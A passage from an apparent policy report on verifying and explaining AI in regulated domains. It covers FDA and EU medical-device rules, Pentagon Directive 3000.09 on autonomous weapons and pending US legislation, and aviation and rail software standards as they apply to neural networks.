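| --- | --- |
| Clinician-review exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) | Binding statute |
| Change control plans, section 515C | Binding statute; making a plan is optional |
| Quality system rule, including ISO 13485 | Binding regulation |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard, recognised by the FDA |
| Guidance on decision support, January 2026 | Final, recommends only |
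| Guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Final, recommends only |
| Guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft, recommends only |

The recommendations matter in practice because the FDA, which wrote them, also reviews the submissions. A manufacturer that relies on a proof instead of a recommended method would benefit from discussing it with the agency before submitting.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

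The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the kind used in chatbots. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI. This status offers priority review and closer contact with reviewers, but it is not permission to sell.

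Several groups have reviewed the public records for the evidence behind these decisions. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the public documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%.

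These figures measure only public disclosure, and manufacturers may have given the FDA more information in confidence. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public record. If that record does not show how a device performed on patients like the hospital's own, the hospital has to run its own tests or trust the FDA's judgement. None of the three studies set out to count how many devices explain their outputs, so they cannot show whether explanations make up for the missing data.

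### Medical device law in the European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has no counterpart to the American exemption for advice that clinicians can check. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Snitem* (C-329/16), under the previous law, that a program that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings for clinicians among the functions that can be exempt. The same program may therefore need a conformity assessment in the EU but no authorisation in the United States.

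Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, which requires a notified body. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A separate rule puts closed-loop treatment systems, which measure the patient and adjust the treatment automatically, in class III. An artificial pancreas is such a system, and its manufacturer must normally carry out a clinical investigation.

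Annex I of the regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art and to account for the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. The device must behave repeatably and reliably, and its design must remove or reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The technical file must include the results of verification and validation, including tests in a simulated or real user environment.

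The AI Act's requirements will come on top of these. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most AI Act duties would then apply to manufacturers only through device law. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left medical devices in Section A. The December proposal is separate legislation and needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. A manufacturer that prepared no AI Act evidence because it expected the proposal to pass would be taking a considerable risk.

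### Whether clinicians need explanations

Utah is trying another way to build confidence in a medical AI, reducing physician review in stages. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

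If the physician found no errors among the first 100 prescriptions, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%, assuming that later patients resembled the first ones. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, but an insulin pump that chose a dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day, so the same rate would mean one or two bad doses daily. Physician review also measures whether a doctor agrees with the prescription, not whether the patient's skin improves.

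The pilot evaluates the AI by checking its results, and some researchers think medicine should generally do the same. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. For example, a heat map may show that the lower part of a lung influenced a network's output, but not whether the network detected pneumonia there or responded to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume that the network relied on whatever they would have looked for. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that researchers only partly understand, such as paracetamol, because long experience and trials support their use. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want thorough validation in varied populations, and they see explanation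 methods as useful mainly to developers and auditors who study a model as a whole.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps explaining an AI model's predictions help clinicians notice its errors. In the experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps therefore gave clinicians little protection against the biased model, though a different kind of explanation might have done better.

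The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation can miss some errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. It would have improved the model's score in a test on similar records, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers found the problem because some of their models were simple enough to read. A trial in which the model guided admissions might also have found it, but would have put patients at risk.

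Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that developers should build readable models rather than attach explanations to unreadable ones. This addresses the problem of unfaithful explanations, but it does not guarantee that users will spot errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

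Another reply is that patients are owed reasons even when the reasons do not improve accuracy. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy. A patient deciding whether to have surgery may reasonably want to know what the recommendation was based on. But a false explanation would not respect her autonomy either, so this argument also depends on methods that explain accurately.

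Current evidence suggests that a clinician at the bedside gains more from good validation than from a heat map. Readable models are most valuable to developers and assessors, who have time to look for errors like the one about asthma. The American exemption fits this evidence poorly because it relies on clinicians to review the reasoning of software whose validation the FDA does not check before sale.

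## Rules for weapons and other military AI

A company that sells an AI-guided weapon to the US military has no independent regulator like the FDA to satisfy. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with AI in weapons. The main rules are orders that defence ministries give their own staff, who pass them on to manufacturers through contracts.

The best known of these rules is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

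Suppose a manufacturer offers a drone that searches a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for half an hour, uses a neural network to recognise air-defence radars in its camera images, and attacks any it finds. The drone is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than particular radars. If she had picked one radar and the drone had only homed in on it, the drone would be semi-autonomous.

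### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Paragraph 1.2.a(2)(c) requires the technology in a weapon and the data behind it to be "explainable by relevant personnel", who must also be able to inspect and audit them. Someone in the military, not just the manufacturer's engineers, must therefore be able to explain them.

The clause covers technologies and data sources, not individual outputs, so it mainly requires a global explanation. An officer might have to explain that the drone's network learned from images taken mostly in deserts and that it sometimes mistakes a truck with a raised antenna for a radar. The clause does not clearly require the drone to report why it attacked a particular object. The directive also does not specify who the "relevant personnel" are, and it requires only an "appropriate" design, given the harm an unintended attack could do. If a contract named these people and stated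 what each must be able to explain, an assessor could test whether they can.

Operators have more specific protection, because the interface must be readily understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. Time and position are measurable, so this clause is easier than most to turn into a formal property. A proof about the drone's software would still depend on accurate position data, which the drone may lose if an enemy jams satellite navigation.

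Section 3 requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour to defeat it. This is difficult to verify formally, because a proof covers only a stated set of inputs and an enemy has reason to look for inputs outside it. For example, camouflage that nobody considered when writing the specification could defeat a network whose proof is correct.

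The directive does not mention formal methods, but it allows them. After the first operational tests, any further changes must be verified and tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use the best methods available to the department and identify any new "operating states". Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require testing the whole weapon again. Model checking, a formal technique that examines every state a model can reach, suits this task well. It could show, for example, that the drone's control software can never go from "deactivated" to "attacking" without a new command from the operator.

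The neural network is harder to keep verified because testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The manufacturer would have to repeat any proof about the network after every update, possibly during a war.

A drone that never attacked anything could pass a safety proof and still be useless, like the network that withheld vancomycin. The directive's glossary addresses this by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

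### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

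The directive gives the officials seven points to check at each stage. Before development, these include whether plans for verification and testing exist. Before fielding, they include the test results, the interface and the legal review. Neither list repeats the explainability clause, so the officials could complete both without asking who can explain the drone's network. The lists address explainability indirectly, through the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

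Some weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects; and
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers.

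The radar-hunting drone fits none of these categories. Even the exempt weapons must go through the verification and testing in Section 3. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover Section 3.

The directive does not cover other systems, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It may therefore not cover a program that recommends targets to staff officers, even though a bad recommendation could lead to as many deaths as a faulty drone.

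The directive is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early research. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the 2023 version clarified the 2012 policy without changing it substantially.

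Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons go through the review. A manufacturer therefore has no public record of what reviewers have accepted as explainable, or of whether anyone has ever offered them a formal proof.

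### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. As of early December, no new version appeared to have been published or credibly reported, although the department may have changed the directive internally. The 2023 text remains the best guide to what officials will ask for, but a manufacturer should ask the contracting officer to state in writing which version applies. Annual reviews could also change the rules several times while a weapon is in development.

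The update might change which weapons need review. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A narrower definition would let more weapons skip review by senior officials, even if the review itself stayed the same.

The memorandum also ordered standardised methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials must submit the methods to two White House offices for review, at suitable levels of classification, but need to publish them only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn whether officials met the deadline or whether the methods include formal ones. The memorandum does not mention formal methods.

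The memorandum requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability as a requirement. It does not forbid explainability either, so a new directive could keep the 2023 clause, but an official who wanted to drop the clause could cite the omission.

Some of the four required qualities are easier to prove formally than others. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", which resembles a property that holds over a stated set of inputs. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so a proof limited to the intended conditions could not establish it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Engineers could prove that the software always executes a stop command it receives, but they would have to test whether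 the radio link delivers the command and whether the operator notices the problem in time. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, has no obvious formal statement.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration had sent the most advanced AI models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. A supplier must also be unable to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps verification, because evidence about one version of a network would be of little use if the supplier could quietly install another.

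### The Senate's proposed law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for verification and testing. It would require weapons to have a way for people to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of "target selection data and logic". The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

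A text approved in committee has no legal force until both chambers pass the same version and the president signs it. Provisions often change or disappear before then, so a manufacturer should rely only on the final act.

The duty to keep records concerns individual attacks, so it could do more for explainability than the directive's clause. For the radar-hunting drone, the data would include the camera images, the network's scores and the version of its weights. The "logic" is harder to record, since a trained network has no readable rules. With the weights and the images, an investigator could at least rerun the decision and see how removing the antenna from the images changed it.

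The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's provisions on review and testing do not mention explainability or formal methods. They call for "an appropriate understanding of the technology" and repeat much of Section 3 of the directive. They also use "verification" unusually, to mean an official's confirmation that a weapon has passed review. A contractor who promised a "verified" weapon under such a law could mean something quite different from what an engineer would expect.

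Each such verification would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants. A manufacturer that retrained the drone's network every week would produce more than 150 versions in that time. Changes would still need testing, but the bill does not specify how different a retrained network must be before it needs a new review.

The bill's exceptions are broader than the directive's in one respect. The directive exempts a supervised weapon that defends a base from the senior review but still requires testing. The bill exempts similar weapons from its overall policy, and its testing duties apply only to systems that the policy covers. Read literally, the bill would not require tests of these weapons, although the department could still require them through its own rules.

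It would also allow an exception for a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary of defense found the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. Such a finding would need comparative trials, because a proof that the drone never leaves its search area would not show that it makes fewer mistakes than a supervised one.

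### The dispute over speed and testing

The Senate draft would give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves the operational test plans of major autonomous weapon programmes and judges whether their verification was rigorous enough. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

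The administration argues that slow approval also leads to deaths. In the June memorandum, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth sees the need to adapt quickly as the lesson of the war in Ukraine, with soldiers and engineers changing weapons together as they learn. He plans to have a new command for autonomous warfare in place by October 2027. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". An untested weapon may fail, but leaving a base without any defence against drones is also dangerous.

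Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, argued the opposite in a 12 June letter to Hegseth obtained by DefenseScoop. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how a new directive might endanger American troops. He wrote that hastily fielded weapons could hit friendly forces or civilians, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases to the United States. An enemy who understood this, he added, could manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident.

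Delays to counter-drone systems are a weak reason to rewrite the directive, because an operator-supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a base is already exempt from the senior review. Most of its delays must have other causes, such as purchasing rules or testing. The argument is stronger for attack drones like the radar hunter, whose network may need frequent retraining as the enemy changes its camouflage.

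Testing those drones thoroughly is slow because it takes many trials to show that errors are rare. Even 300 live trials without a mistaken attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only if the trials resembled combat. Simulation can add many more trials, but its results depend on how well it imitates the battlefield. Formal verification could save time on the parts of the weapon that have precise specifications, because a computer can repeat a proof on each new version, in some cases within minutes. It would not replace trials of how the network performs in smoke, against decoys or over an unfamiliar landscape. The test office oversees those trials, so better software tools are a weak justification for the cuts.

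### The system safety standard

Directive 3000.09 also requires weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The standard covers military systems in general, with or without AI, and concerns mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Engineers normally rate a hazard by its severity and probability. The standard treats software differently, because nobody can reliably estimate from past data how often a new software function will fail. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the "level of rigor", or how deeply they must analyse and test the software:

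| Index | Required work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Safety testing |
| 5 | No further safety work, once engineers have established that the software does not affect safety |

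The drone's network could kill a friendly soldier, and people may not have time to stop it, so its index is 1. The index would stay at 1 even if an independent mechanism could detect the error and stop the attack in time, because the possible harm would still be death. It would fall to 2 if a person had to complete each attack command and the system had redundant protection against each hazard, but the weapon might then no longer be autonomous.

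Index 1 requires analysis of code, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about which objects the drone will attack, because that depends on the network's trained weights. Proofs about the trained network could provide some of this information, but the standard does not require formal methods at any level, so the manufacturer and the programme's safety staff would have to agree to use them.

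They could also agree to do less work. If a team omits the work for index 1, the standard classifies the resulting risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. An assessor should therefore check both the index the team assigned and the work it did.

### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

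Article 36 does not mention explainability, verification or formal methods, or prescribe what evidence reviewers need. States do not have to publish the results of their reviews. In practice, reviewers need technical evidence, because the protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A lawyer reviewing the radar-hunting drone would have to know how often it confuses a military radar with a civilian weather radar, and in which surroundings. A proof that small changes to an image do not change the network's output would not show whether that output was correct.

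She also has to decide when retraining has turned the drone into a new weapon. The article sets no threshold for this and has no emergency exception. By contrast, the Coons-Reed bill would let a US official temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict.

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and has a separate policy on military AI. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry, not only in weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to achieve this. Because it includes outputs, this principle goes further than the American clause on technologies and data sources, and it would give a British operator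 a better case for asking why the drone selected a particular object.

JSP 936 does not require formal verification, although the ministry once required it for other software. In 1991 its interim Defence Standard 00-55 made formal methods compulsory for safety-critical software in military equipment. In 2004 the ministry replaced that approach with one that lets contractors choose their methods and justify them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A contractor can still offer a proof, but must explain why the proof matters for the safety of the whole weapon.

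### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, which call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessment during design and testing. The principles do not mention explainability or formal methods. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban could make a weapon illegal for lack of explainability, which is a design fault under the American directive.

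The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's account, reports that an overwhelming majority of states wanted a mandate for a treaty, but the convention requires consensus. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that an expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding.

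The talks have therefore created no international duty to explain or verify the AI in a weapon, and the convention is unlikely to produce one before 2028. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate it outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

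## Rules for aviation, rail, nuclear and energy systems

Unlike a weapons manufacturer, a company that makes flight controls, railway signals or reactor protection systems must satisfy an independent regulator. The standards in these industries recognised mathematical proof long before anyone proposed putting neural networks on aircraft. But they assume that people write software from written requirements, which is not how neural networks are made. Regulators are therefore preparing new rules for learned software, and most are still drafts.

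### When a proof can replace a test in aviation

Airworthiness regulations are binding and require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable. Regulators usually take this to mean less than about one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show a rate this low, because by the same formula as for the insulin doses, 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous testing.

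DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore assigns no failure rate to software. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. It sets objectives for how engineers develop and check software, and the number of objectives grows with the harm a failure could cause:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
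| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must make the warning sound at least once, so that every statement runs. At level B, they must also include a case in which the warning does not sound. At level A, they must also show that changing either the altitude or the landing gear position alone can change the outcome.

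The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as one way to comply with the regulations, but it is not law and not the only way to comply.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a formal proof may replace a test. Engineers must write the requirement and the model in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, and they must justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that the compiled program preserves it. Some tests remain compulsory, because only a run on the real computer can show that the program works with that hardware. Under the previous edition of the standard, Airbus was already using proofs to replace some unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, for the A380.

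A proof has no test cases, so DO-333 replaces the coverage requirements in the table with other checks. Engineers must show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or surplus functions.

They also need a trustworthy tool. If a tool replaces a verification step and nobody checks its output, DO-178C requires engineers to qualify it, meaning to show that it is reliable enough for its task. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a similar principle for AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if somebody independently verifies all their output.

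### Grades for proof and for AI in industry and rail

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million. EN 50128, the European standard for railway control and protection software, uses the same levels. Both standards rate software techniques for each level, and a company has to justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique or using one that is "not recommended".

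| Standard and technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 (2010), formal methods for requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| IEC 61508 (2010), formal proof for verification | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| IEC 61508 (2010), AI for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
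| EN 50128 (2011), formal methods for requirements | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| EN 50128 (2011), formal proof for verification | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| EN 50128 (2011), AI for fault correction | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Neither standard requires formal proof, even at SIL 4, but rail companies have used it widely, most famously on the automated lines of the Paris metro.

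The grade for AI applies only to "fault correction", which means using AI to work out, while the system is running, how to recover from a fault. Read literally, the entry does not cover a network that recognises obstacles on the track, and neither does any other entry in the tables. An assessor could still reasonably apply the same caution to such a network.

IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard. EN 50128 has had more legal force, because the EU's 2016 technical specification for train control listed it as mandatory. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, merging it with the standard for software on board trains. EN 50716 still grades techniques by integrity level, but a company should check each grade in the new tables instead of carrying over the old ones.

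### The traceability problem

Suppose a gas valve must close when the pressure exceeds 80 bar. In ordinary software, some line of code compares the pressure with 80, and an assessor can trace the requirement to that line. Tracing every requirement this way reveals missing functions. The assessor can also trace each line back to the requirement it serves, which reveals functions that nobody asked for.

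A network trained on the plant's records might close the valve just as reliably, but none of its weights represents 80 bar. Most of the weights influence every output, so individual weights cannot be matched to particular requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, describes this as a gap in current certification. The machine develops the low-level design itself, and people cannot directly trace that design to the functions they need.

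Test coverage is also not a meaningful measure for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

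A formal proof can solve part of the problem, because an engineer could prove that the network closes the valve for every input above 80 bar without tracing that requirement to individual weights. The proof would be stronger evidence for the requirement than a trace, which shows only where the code addresses it. However, it would not reveal surplus behaviour. The network might also close the valve at 40 bar whenever two sensors disagree slightly, cutting off the gas for no reason. The engineer could rule this out by proving a second property, but only if she thought to specify it.

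The DO-333 requirement that a set of requirements be complete is therefore a serious obstacle. It is easier to meet this requirement when a network imitates an existing algorithm, because the algorithm defines the right output for every input. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, compress a table of advice for avoiding mid-air collisions. A network that recognises runways has no such reference, because nobody can write down what every possible image of a runway looks like, so training examples replace most written requirements.

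### EASA's concept papers

EASA has responded with learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements, and that it handles new inputs well enough. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets objectives for this in systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA describes these objectives as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". They can still become binding on a particular product, because EASA may impose special conditions where its existing rules do not fit. EASA reports in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects this way.

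Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the aircraft AI company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process from their earlier project. In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second half, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The second check matters for formal proofs because engineers may round a network's weights to fit them onto a small computer, and a proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to the rounded ones.

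Developers must also define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a camera that helps pilots land, these might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and paved runways. The training and test data must represent those conditions. A formal proof requires a numerically defined set of inputs, but nobody has an exact numerical description of every daylight image of a runway. A developer who offers a proof therefore has to explain how much of the domain it covers.

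One objective requires quantifiable limits on how badly a model might perform on new data. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 NASA presentation by Brat, identifies a difficulty with the methods suggested in an early draft, which assume that test data and operational data come from the same statistical distribution. This is probably true of flight trajectories, since airlines produce so many similar ones, but not of camera images from unfamiliar airports. Test results can also mislead if developers randomly divide the frames of a video between training and testing, because the network has then already seen near-copies of the test images. To avoid this, Brat's team assigned whole blocks of video to either training or testing and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

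Brat also matched NASA's formal tools to EASA's objectives. FRET translates structured English requirements into logic and checks whether any system could satisfy all of them at once. Prophecy looks for regions of inputs in which a network probably always gives the same kind of output, then tries to prove that it does. At the time, FRET could not express probabilistic requirements such as "detect the runway in 99% of images", which was a considerable gap because many requirements for neural networks take this form.

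EASA now treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence, but none of its objectives requires a proof. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, along with runtime monitors and automatic test generation. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded from a joint trial that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

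### Explanations for engineers and pilots

The concept paper separates two kinds of explainability, as in the insulin example. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to justify the model's behaviour or find the cause of an error. Operational explainability must give pilots and air traffic controllers "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" at a suitable level of detail and the right time. An explanation that takes a minute to read might help a crew plan a diversion but would be useless just before landing.

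FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the company intends to make the software's reasoning traceable to the crew. This differs from traceability in DO-178C, because a crew could follow the stated reasons for a recommendation even if no engineer could link the network's weights to requirements.

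If full insight into a network is not possible, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on an aircraft. If that meant applying DO-178C unchanged at the higher levels, it would rule out almost every neural network. EASA instead aims for the same confidence through different evidence. That seems reasonable if the new evidence reveals surplus behaviour as well as tracing does in ordinary code, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

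### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules. The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law, so EASA has to translate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. The NPA contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. In its summary, EASA says it expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety, but does not mention formal methods or any other verification technique.

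EASA told Halldale that the framework classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to the possible effect on safety. The framework initially limits how critical an AI system can be. It also prohibits safety-related systems from learning in operation, so developers must retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Any proof about the network therefore stays valid until the next update.

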